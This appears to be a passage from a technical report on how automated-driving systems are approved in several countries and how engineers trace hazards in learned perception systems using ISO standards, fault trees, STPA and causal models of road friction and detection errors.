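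Japan's transport ministry approved the first level 3 car, a Honda Legend that could drive itself in slow motorway traffic, in November 2020. Honda reported that it had simulated about ten million situations and driven about 1.3 million kilometres on motorways during development. These figures show how widely Honda tested the system, but not whether the company understood why any of the situations were dangerous.

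In May 2023, a level 4 service opened in the town of Eiheiji, where small electric carts follow a former railway line at up to 12 km/h. That October a cart touched a parked bicycle, and the operator suspended the service. The developers said the camera software had not been trained on enough images of bicycles. Both the ministry and the prefecture's commission had approved the service, which ran on a very simple route, despite this gap in the training data.

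### United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will set out what "safely" means, and the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

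The Act leaves the list of documents to later regulations. The government called for evidence on the safety principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no vehicle can hold an authorisation yet. The nearest example of an approval is Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system that the government allowed on British motorways in April 2023, but it is only level 2.

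The Act is more specific about what happens after authorisation. Under it, the responsible company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. British officials may therefore learn a good deal about how a system failed, whatever the regulations eventually require before authorisation.

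### China

China led the drafting of the core of the Global Technical Regulation and submitted dozens of proposals, some on testing and validation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June 2026 its industry ministry said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards. These will add more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, and stronger rules on training and informing users. The ministry did not specify any tests, so it is too early to say how much the standards will add to the UN text's provisions on testing.

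Until the standards are ready, manufacturers can use a pilot scheme that began in November 2023. A manufacturer applies together with the company that will operate the cars, and the product must pass tests and a safety assessment before the ministry admits it. In December 2025, the ministry issued the first two level 3 permits, both for a small ODD. A Changan model may drive itself in congestion at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both on specified roads.

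### United States

No US federal standard covers how an ADS drives. A company that adds an ADS to a car that meets the existing standards needs no federal permission for the driving software. NHTSA examines a vehicle beforehand only if the manufacturer applies for an exemption from a standard written with human drivers in mind, for instance because the vehicle has no brake pedal.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied for such an exemption for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Its application included an owner's manual, an airbag label and confidential appendices. NHTSA (2026) invited public comments until 10 April, and then granted an exemption that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The exemption covers up to 5,000 vehicles, compared with a demonstration fleet of 105, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

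To qualify for the exemption, the vehicle legally had to be at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wants to be sure the ADS behaves as it should. Zoox therefore has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption. The agency made its finding about the vehicle before deployment, but it will assess much of the vehicle's driving once it is on the road.

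For other vehicles, the main federal source of information is a standing order that requires companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs between June and December 2025, and 787 involving level 2 systems. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In an investigation, NHTSA can demand documents and answers, including about software. It can therefore ask why a car failed to stop, but usually only after the failure has happened.

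NHTSA also intends to write a standard for driving itself. The Office of Management and Budget lists a rule that would identify "behavioral competencies" and assess each with objective, practicable and repeatable tests, with a first notice due in October 2026. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. The work follows incidents in which cars from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

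US federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can find out for itself whether its vehicle complies. The American standard is therefore likely to cover only how a vehicle behaves, which can be tested on a track with cones. It could not require an explanation of why a construction zone is dangerous, because two competent assessors might disagree about whether the explanation is good enough.

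California asks manufacturers for more, including a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A manufacturer must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a light vehicle commercially. For heavy vehicles, each stage requires 500,000 miles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change, including a new level of automation, that require a modified permit and further safety-case work. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, after deployment.

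### American objections to the UN text

In January 2026, NHTSA asked whether the draft Global Technical Regulation was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with federal standards and how it would affect innovation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, submitted the longest list of objections but still urged the government to vote for the text.

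The Alliance argued that nobody can yet measure whether an ADS drives as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It also objected to the rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", since sensors can be obscured and other road users can behave unpredictably. The Alliance is right that physics makes some collisions unavoidable, but its objection is weakened by the fact that the rule forbids causing collisions, not being involved in them. Whether an ADS can meet the rule depends on how authorities decide what caused a crash.

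Another objection was that the text requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance warned of an "infinite test space". More testing won't solve this problem. A manufacturer can narrow the space only by arguing that some conditions make no difference to its system, for example that the colour of a parked car does not affect braking. That is a claim about causes, so a manufacturer that wants to limit testing has a reason to investigate them.

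The Alliance's main legal objection was to NHTSA reviewing safety cases before deployment, which it described as a form of type approval that the agency has neither the authority nor the staff to carry out. It proposed that NHTSA instead audit documents and concentrate on monitoring vehicles after deployment. It also doubted that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as envisaged in the text. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but the UN's own group on artificial intelligence was set up partly because authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development.

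The Alliance also pointed out that safety cases and incident analyses could become evidence in American lawsuits. If a company writes down that glare hides pedestrians from its camera, an injured pedestrian's lawyer may read this to a jury. The Alliance wants legal protection for such internal analyses. Without it, a company might hesitate to record the causal knowledge that a safety case is supposed to contain. But protection could also keep that knowledge from the people its cars injure.

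State officials wanted more review. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the text and asked NHTSA to adopt pre-approval of safety cases. It also asked for independent reviewers, public summaries and an explicit duty to obey all local traffic laws. The Alliance considers that duty unworkable as a federal standard because local laws vary and often call for judgement.

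Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, agreed with the Alliance that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria, but warned that without independent assessment, safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked for reports of miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) made milder comments, asking that reporting duties be proportionate and leave existing privacy law in place.

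NHTSA's notice of July 2026 does not answer these comments one by one, but the agency's actions since the consultation partly address them. The United States voted for the UN text on 24 June. It is developing the objective tests that the Alliance asked for, but it has not announced the general review before deployment that AAMVA wanted. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicted in March that the country "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations. The national strategy of September 2026 fits this prediction. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, explains that the strategy creates no binding obligations and aims to win recognition abroad for American self-certification.

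### What an assessor can ask about a learned system

Suppose a manufacturer wants to deploy an end-to-end driving system, and an official wants to know why it slows down near a school bus. The official's position depends on the regulatory regime.

| Regime | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The KBA can ask while it reviews the risk assessment and system description | The KBA can obtain stored driving data |
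| Japan | The ministry can ask while it examines the equipment | Authorities can follow up accidents |
| United Kingdom | Depends on regulations still to come | Inspectors can investigate, and withholding safety information is a crime |
| China | The ministry can ask during the pilot's safety assessment | The standards still in preparation may add duties |
| United States (federal) | NHTSA has no general review, and can ask only if the vehicle needs an exemption | NHTSA receives crash reports and can demand answers in an investigation |
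| California | The state can ask when it reviews the safety case | The state receives collision and mileage data and can restrict the fleet |

None of these regimes clearly requires the manufacturer to investigate the network itself. The manufacturer could reply that the training recordings contained many school buses and that the car stopped for the bus in every test. A German or Japanese official who found this unconvincing could withhold approval until the manufacturer did further experiments. A US federal official would usually have no approval to withhold, and would have to wait for incident reports or evidence of a defect before acting.

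## Tracing a hazard back to its causes

Manufacturers study hazards in much the same way whatever a country's rules require. Engineers list the dangerous things the vehicle could do, trace each one back to possible causes, and record the results in the safety case. The rules largely leave the choice of method to the manufacturer. Voluntary international standards provide much of the missing guidance and give assessors something to compare the work with.

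### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. A malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a cracked solder joint, or from a systematic error, such as a programming mistake present in every car of that model. The standard assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended.

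ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which can arise without any fault. ISO (2022) distinguishes two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for, as when nobody specified how the system should handle an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. BSI lists the British version, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as current but under review.

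A functional insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a reaction in the system, which then contributes to hazardous behaviour. Engineers should call a suspected cause a "potential" triggering condition until they have established that it can have this effect. One test the standard suggests is to inject the suspected condition and see how the system responds.

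ISO concedes that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault. But engineers repair a fault by restoring the behaviour they specified, while fixing an insufficiency may require a different specification, a better sensor or a narrower ODD.

### A pedestrian in low sun

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a low winter sun while a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. Each camera pixel can measure light only up to a maximum, and the glare pushes much of the image to that maximum, so the pedestrian's outline fades into the background. The detection network would normally recognise the pedestrian at 45 metres, but now does so only at 17 metres.

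The car needs half a second to process a detection and apply the brakes, and travels about 7 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 14 metres, so the car needs about 21 metres to stop. With a detection at 45 metres, it stops with 24 metres to spare. With a detection at 17 metres, it hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. No part has broken. In the terms of ISO 21448, the chain looks like this:

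| What happens | Term |
|---|---|
| The sun shines into the camera while a pedestrian is ahead | Triggering condition |
| The camera and network cannot pick out a person against strong glare | Functional insufficiency |
| The list of detected objects lacks the pedestrian for two seconds | Output insufficiency |
| The car starts braking late | Hazardous behaviour |
| The car brakes late with a pedestrian in its path | Hazardous event |
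| The car hits the pedestrian | Harm |

The table does not show how long an error must last to be dangerous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) criticises ISO 21448 for lacking a concept for this. A single missed detection is usually harmless because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long run of misses leaves too little room to stop. If the camera in the example takes ten images a second, the car can still stop in time if it misses the pedestrian in 17 consecutive images after the 45-metre point, but not if it misses 18.

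An average error rate can hide this danger because it does not show whether misses are independent or clustered. If the network missed the pedestrian in a fifth of all low-sun images and the misses were independent, a run of 18 would occur less than once in a trillion approaches. But glare persists from one image to the next, so the misses cluster and long runs are much more likely. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to find out what the errors have in common.

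Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort the conditions of a scenario by what they affect. The colour of an obstacle affects only the camera image, road friction affects only the harm in a collision, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. A triggering condition must affect the system's input, so ice on the road is not a triggering condition for the missed pedestrian, although it would increase the harm from the late braking.

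### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have found that the car detects pedestrians late in low sun | Engineers have tested the car under street lighting, and it copes |
| Unknown | The car would miss a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, but nobody has tried this | The car would stop for a pedestrian on stilts, but nobody has tried this |

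Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Once a scenario is known, they can look for a remedy that makes it no longer hazardous. They aim to reduce the risk from both known and unknown scenarios to an acceptable level, which the manufacturer has to define in advance.

In *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Khan and Vijay describe, as an example, a system that reads speed limits from road signs. The software mistakes a figure for lives saved, shown on a billboard, for a speed limit. The car could slow abruptly with another vehicle close behind. As a remedy, the system compares each reading with the limit stored in a map and alerts the driver if they differ.

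This remedy works even if no one knows why the software confused a billboard with a road sign, and it also covers other misread signs wherever the map is right. However, it needs a driver to respond. For a level 4 system, the engineers would have to decide which source the car should rely on, and to do that they would need to know what makes each one fail.

### Analysis by fault tree

A fault tree starts with one undesired event and works down to the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

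In the low-sun example, the event at the top is a collision with the pedestrian. It requires a pedestrian in the car's path AND late braking. The braking may be late because the brakes respond slowly, OR the planner responds slowly, OR the pedestrian is missing from the object list. If the car also has a lidar, the pedestrian is missing only when the camera AND the lidar fail to detect them. The causes below the camera branch are a broken camera, a dirty windscreen and a saturated image.

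The tree shows which combinations of events are enough for a collision, and engineers can calculate how likely each combination is. Suppose the sun is low in 1 of every 100 encounters with pedestrians, and the camera misses the pedestrian in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. Its overall miss rate is then 1 in 1,000. Sunlight also adds noise to the lidar's receiver, so suppose the lidar has the same miss rate for the same reason. An engineer who treats the two failures as independent multiplies the rates and expects both sensors to miss the pedestrian in one encounter in a million.

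The correct figure is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher because the low sun is a common cause of both failures. The lidar protects well against a broken camera but much less well against glare. ISO 21448 lists the analysis of common triggering conditions as a method for this problem, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to path-planning software.

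NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree models only the faults the analyst considers realistic, not every possible cause of failure. An analyst who has never thought about sunlight in a lidar receiver will leave it out of the tree, calculate a hazard probability of one in a million, and not notice the omission.

### Analysis by STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed in 2004, treats safety as a control problem. According to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), it identifies many causes of hazards that involve no failed component.

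The loss of a spacecraft is an example of such a cause. INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, describes a lander whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded during descent. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software met its requirements, but they did not cover this sensor noise, which the engineers knew about.

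*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that could lead to those actions. In the low-sun example, the loss is injury to a pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car has too little room to stop. The planner is the controller, which acts through the brakes and receives feedback from the sensors.

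A control action can be unsafe in four ways, according to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*. Applied to braking, they are:

- The car does not brake for a pedestrian.
- The car brakes hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.
- The car brakes too early or too late.
- The car stops braking too soon or brakes for too long.

The last item raises the possibility that the car detects the pedestrian in the shade of a tree, starts braking, and then releases the brakes when the glare returns and the pedestrian disappears from the object list. This is easy to overlook in a fault tree built around late braking.

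The analysts then ask why the planner would brake late. A controller acts on a model of its surroundings built from feedback, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. In this car, the planner treats an empty object list as a clear road, even when the list is empty because the camera is blinded. The camera, network and planner may each meet their requirements, including the network's average detection rate. The cause of the late braking is that nobody specified a signal for how far the car can see.

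The planner could use that signal to choose its speed. If the car can reliably detect pedestrians only within 17 metres, it can still stop in time from 44 km/h, so slowing down by 6 km/h would have prevented the collision.

STPA could also lead the analysts to causes elsewhere in the design. To prevent braking for shadows, engineers may have made the software wait for several consistent detections before it adds an object to the list. This lengthens the delay in glare. The ODD check may also classify a cloudless sky as good weather and allow the highest speed when glare impairs the camera most.

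STPA does not calculate how often any of this happens or how much a lidar reduces the risk. The fault tree does, but an analyst who builds it by asking which component failed would probably miss the ambiguous empty list. A careful analyst could add the missing signal to a fault tree, though, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that extends fault trees to functional insufficiencies. Czarnecki and Kuwajima adapt fault trees so that an event can be a pattern of errors over time.

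STPA depends on the analyst's imagination too. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper that uses STPA to find triggering conditions, reports that critics mainly object to the method's lack of practical guidance. STPA prompts analysts to ask why the planner's model might be wrong, but they need to know about cameras to identify low sun as a possible cause.

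### Errors without a faulty part

Both analyses end at the detection network. Its output depends on millions of numerical weights, none of which is faulty. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) explains that existing methods for analysing systems whose internal logic is visible cannot be applied directly to such networks.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, addresses this problem. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. The document extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It proposes "a causal model for understanding the sources of functional insufficiencies" in an AI system, and derives safety requirements and risk-reduction measures from that model (ISO, 2024). The other standards still cover vehicle-level hazard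 analysis.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a model of this general kind. An input acts as a triggering condition and exposes an insufficiency in the trained network, which then produces an erroneous output. The error becomes a failure if later checks in the software do not catch it. The insufficiency comes from limitations in the training data or the network's architecture. Engineers therefore look for the cause in how they built the network rather than in a defective part.

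Suppose the network misses 20% of pedestrians in low sun, and the engineers suspect that the training data contained too few low-sun images. They could add 5,000 such images and retrain the network. If the miss rate fell to 4%, the improvement might have come from the low-sun images or just from having more data. The engineers could test this by training another network with 5,000 additional ordinary images instead. If that network still missed about 20%, changing the training data would have given them good evidence that the shortage of low-sun images was a cause of the misses, without their having to identify any of the weights responsible.

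Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a network makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete, so engineers have to check again that the network detects pedestrians in rain and at night.

They also have to choose test images that match the conditions on the road. Burton expresses this requirement as an average weighted by how often each input occurs in the ODD. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images of pedestrians, 100 of them in low sun. The original network misses 20 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, an overall rate of 1.2%. On a commuter route where a fifth of winter encounters involve low sun, the expected rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%. The network would therefore meet a 2% limit in the test but exceed it on that route. Burton adds that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure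 rate is an approximation.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. According to the framework, no one has yet done this for level 3 systems. Setting such targets would be harder still for an end-to-end system, which may have no separate pedestrian detector to assign one to. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles and finds that both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 offer incomplete solutions, particularly for response times and for keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values.

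ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the development of a whole ADS at levels 3 and 4, from the safety strategy to operation on the road. The November 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), ties each safety case to a particular feature in a particular environment. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The draft exempts systems already in operation or under development before publication, so an assessor cannot assume that every manufacturer has followed the standard.

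UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. It lists what a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but prescribes no design or pass mark. For machine learning, the manufacturer has to argue that its training and test data are acceptable, that the network tolerates variation in its inputs, and that later changes will not make it unsafe. Like the ISO documents, UL 4600 lets manufacturers use a network whose errors they cannot trace to a faulty part, if their argument about data, tests and safeguards is good enough.

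### How an assessor recognises weak work

Some hazard analyses list causes that merely rename the hazard. For example, "the car braked late because of insufficient perception performance" means only that the car did not perceive the pedestrian in time. An assessor can check for this by asking when the problem would occur and what change would prevent it. If the stated cause is "the camera saturates when the sun is low and directly ahead", the assessor can expect trouble on winter mornings and infer that a different camera or a lower speed might prevent it.

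Even published examples can be vague in this way. ISO illustrates triggering conditions with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and it identifies the condition as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road sign". This shows how to use the term but would be useless in a safety case. Khan and Vijay at first give "misreading of sign boards" as the triggering event, which is the error itself. They later describe a billboard with a number on it, which a tester can reproduce.

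An assessor should also be suspicious if every triggering condition comes from a recorded failure. A test fleet that drives only in summer, between nine and five, may never encounter a low sun. ISO 21448 lists field experience as only one method of finding triggering conditions, alongside the analysis of requirements, boundary values, system architecture and algorithms. The assessor can ask which method engineers used to find each condition. The list is much better evidence that the engineers understand the system if they predicted some conditions before anyone observed them, and then confirmed them by testing.

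The safety case also needs an argument about triggering conditions that nobody has found. ISO's example of such evidence is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Engineers can also use how often testing still reveals new triggering conditions. Suppose a test fleet has recorded 400 hazardous reactions, and 12 of them had triggering conditions that occurred only once. By a statistical rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next hazardous reaction will have a new kind of trigger is about 12 in 400, or 3%. This estimate holds only if future driving resembles the test driving, and it does not measure how severe the new hazard would be. A manufacturer that reports only that it has fixed every known problem has not addressed the unknown hazardous scenarios.

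### What the developers know and what the network uses

Fault trees, STPA and the causal graphs of Koopmann and colleagues all record what developers know about causes, but even an excellent analysis does not show that the trained network uses that knowledge. The engineers in the low-sun example may have identified the glare correctly, confirmed its effect with a lamp on a test track, added training images and measured a lower miss rate. But the network may have learned to find pedestrians in glare by their long shadows, which stretch towards the camera. It would then do well on open roads and miss a pedestrian standing in the shade of a building.

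The fault tree and the STPA would look the same whether the network had learned to recognise people or shadows. An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists some measures relevant to this problem, such as checking which features a network has selected and producing saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence its output. These measures appear in an annex labelled "informative", so a manufacturer can conform to the document without using them.

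## Building and checking a causal model of a traffic hazard

A hazard analysis can record that ice lengthens braking distances without showing how much danger ice adds on the road, or how much of that danger a proposed rule would remove. Koopmann and colleagues want to calculate both, and they want the results to hold for a whole class of vehicles so that manufacturers don't each have to study ice from scratch.

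Their method builds on criticality analysis, which Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues proposed in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* as a way to reduce the endless variety of traffic to a manageable set of dangers and explanations. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation if the situation continues unchanged. A criticality phenomenon is a factor associated with higher criticality, such as a slippery road or a parked van that hides a cyclist.

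The approach assumes that the relevant phenomena are limited in number and leave traces in a growing stock of data and knowledge. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence for both assumptions, at least for level 4 and 5 cars in German cities, but describes it as non-conclusive. The analysis would miss a danger too new to have left any trace.

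Much of this research took place in a publicly funded German project designed with approval in mind. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the testing organisation TÜV Süd worked on determining criticality in the project, which aimed to establish simulation as a valid method in homologation. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) states that homologation requires a safety case. The UN rules support this claim, which is narrower than Koopmann and colleagues' claim about causal understanding.

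### Eleven steps and four queries

Koopmann and colleagues organise the work around four causal queries:

- Q1: Do the causes in the model explain how the phenomenon arises?
- Q2: How strongly does the phenomenon affect criticality?
- Q3: How much of the measured criticality does the phenomenon explain?
- Q4: How far does a safety principle reduce criticality?

| Step | What the analysts do | Query |
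|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the phenomenon so that they can observe it | |
| 2 | Check that it goes together with measured criticality | |
| 3 | Check that no existing model already explains it | Q1 |
| 4 | Draw a causal graph and state its context | |
| 5 | Check that the graph explains how the phenomenon arises | Q1 |
| 6 | Check that the phenomenon explains enough of the criticality | Q3 |
| 7 | Estimate the effect and decide whether it matters | Q2 |
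| 8 | Estimate how strong and how controllable the other variables are | Q2 |
| 9 | Choose variables to act on | |
| 10 | Derive a safety principle | |
| 11 | Test whether the principle works | Q4 |

The analysis can end at step 2, 3 or 7 if the phenomenon turns out to be irrelevant or already explained. If the graph fails at step 5 or 6, the analysts redraw it. If the principle fails at step 11, they look for other variables to act on.

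### Measuring the danger of a slippery road

Koopmann and colleagues' main example is reduced friction between tyres and road. They count friction as reduced when its coefficient is at most 0.4. On a level road, a car can then brake at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, compared with 7 or more on dry asphalt. Their calculation compares the phenomenon's presence with its absence, so they need a threshold to turn friction into a yes-or-no variable.

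They also need a criticality metric, a formula that turns a traffic situation into a number. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many available metrics and finds that most capture only some aspects of criticality. Time to collision, for example, works well when one car follows another. At a junction, a simple version often returns infinity because it predicts that two crossing cars will miss each other, however narrowly.

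For friction, Koopmann and colleagues chose two metrics that work without a second vehicle. The brake threat number is the deceleration the driving task requires divided by the deceleration available. The steer threat number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. Suppose a car must brake at 3 metres per second squared to stop at a junction. If it can brake at 7, the brake threat number is 0.43. If ice limits it to 1, the number is 3, and any value above 1 means the car cannot stop in time.

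Koopmann and colleagues initially take the larger of the two numbers. In their detailed example, they leave open how to combine them, because that would require calibration experiments. They use only the brake threat number in the 2025 journal version.

Part of the result follows from how the metric is defined. Friction largely determines the available deceleration, which is the denominator of the brake threat number, so halving the grip roughly doubles that number if the car drives the same way. Data are still needed to find out how often roads are slippery and how hard cars have to brake on them. But a large effect on this metric would mostly confirm known physics and would not show how many more crashes occur.

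### The graph and its context

In Pearl's theory, a causal model begins with a graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly influence the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct influence. No path of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

The model also contains a function for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes in the graph and an error term. The error term represents all influences on the variable from outside the graph. In a full causal model, the error terms are independent of one another. Analysts rarely know the functions, but they can often estimate an effect from the graph and data alone.

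The friction graph has about fifty variables, covering the weather, the road surface, the planned manoeuvre, the vehicle, tyre physics and the metric. In one chain, precipitation and air temperature affect ice, ice affects friction, and friction affects the available deceleration and the threat numbers.

No graph could cover every situation in which a road is slippery, so Koopmann and colleagues add a context, a set of statements that the analysts take as true. In the friction case, the context states that the road has a bend or a junction, that there are no roadworks or other temporary changes, and that no other vehicle affects what the car does. Such conditions simplify the graph but reduce the number of situations it covers.

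The condition about other vehicles severely limits the model. It can describe a lone car sliding on an icy bend, but not a queue of cars braking on the same ice. If one driver brakes because another does, and the other then reacts, the arrows form a loop. Koopmann and colleagues suggest models that represent each moment separately, but leave them for future work. Until someone builds such models, the friction case explains little about traffic beyond how a car loses grip.

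### Setting a variable from outside

Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x). To calculate its effect, analysts delete the function that determines X, set X to x, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into X. The expression P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of the outcome Y after this change, whereas P(Y | X = x) is its probability among cases where X happened to equal x.

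Researchers may not ice a public road to measure how ice affects crashes, but they can sometimes estimate such an effect from ordinary traffic data if they have measured the right set of other variables, S. For the effect of X on Y, the back-door criterion requires that S contain no variable that X affects, directly or indirectly, and that S block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

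S blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B). S also blocks a path that has a variable where two arrows meet (A → M ← B), as long as S contains neither that variable nor any of its effects. Adding such a variable to S can create a misleading association, so it isn't safe to measure and adjust for everything.

If S meets the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

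P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

Analysts calculate the risk separately for each value of S, then average the results according to how common each value is overall.

In an invented example, 3,000 of 10,000 traffic situations occur in rain. Friction is low in 80% of the rainy situations and, for reasons such as overnight frost, in 10% of the dry ones. Drivers slow down when they see rain.

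| Weather | Friction | Situations | Critical | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Low | 2,400 | 240 | 0.10 |
| Rain | Normal | 600 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Dry | Low | 700 | 210 | 0.30 |
| Dry | Normal | 6,300 | 378 | 0.06 |

Of the 3,100 situations with low friction, 450 were critical, a risk of 0.145. Of the 6,900 with normal friction, 390 were critical, a risk of 0.057. Low friction therefore appears to make a critical situation about 2.6 times as likely.

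Rain is a confounder here because it lowers friction and also makes people drive more slowly. Adjusting for it gives the following risks:

- Low friction: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24
- Normal friction: 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.048

The ratio is now 5. The effect looks smaller in the raw data because 77% of the low-friction situations occurred in rain, when drivers were already being careful, while 91% of the normal-friction situations occurred in dry conditions.

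The difference affects decisions about safety measures. Suppose engineers could give every car normal grip at all times. They would expect the number of critical situations to fall from 840 to about 565 based on the raw figures, but to 480 based on the adjusted ones.

Both estimates describe the drivers who produced the data, so an assessor has to check whose driving that was. If rain affects risk only because people slow down, an ADS that kept its dry-weather speed in rain would also keep the dry-weather risks of 0.30 and 0.06, and the total would rise from 840 to 1,344.

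### When the association points the wrong way

Confounding can also lead engineers to choose a measure that does harm. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented data in which a camera-based detector misses 5.5% of objects. Sunny weather makes objects brighter, and it also makes detection easier for other reasons.

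Brightening the images raises the miss rate, even though Gansch and colleagues' probability tables imply a lower miss rate for objects in bright light (4.8%) than for objects in medium light (5.3%). The bright objects mostly appeared in sunshine. With the weather held to its usual mix, the tables give a miss rate of about 5.9% if every object were bright and 5.1% if every object were in medium light. When Gansch and colleagues add a filter that shifts images towards high brightness, the miss rate rises to 5.66%. A filter that shifts them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

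These changes amount to 16 more or 11 fewer misses per 10,000 objects, and the example has only three variables. But the example shows that an engineer who relied on the association would have made the detector worse.

Gansch and colleagues also model a system with two sensors, again with invented data. Dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and separately impairs the other. Comparing scenes with and without hidden objects suggests that removing occlusion would cut missed detections by a factor of 2.5. The causal calculation gives 2.0, because some of the misses in scenes with hidden objects come from the traffic's effect on the other sensor. An ordinary fault tree would not show this because it assumes its basic events are independent.

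### Indicators of a good model

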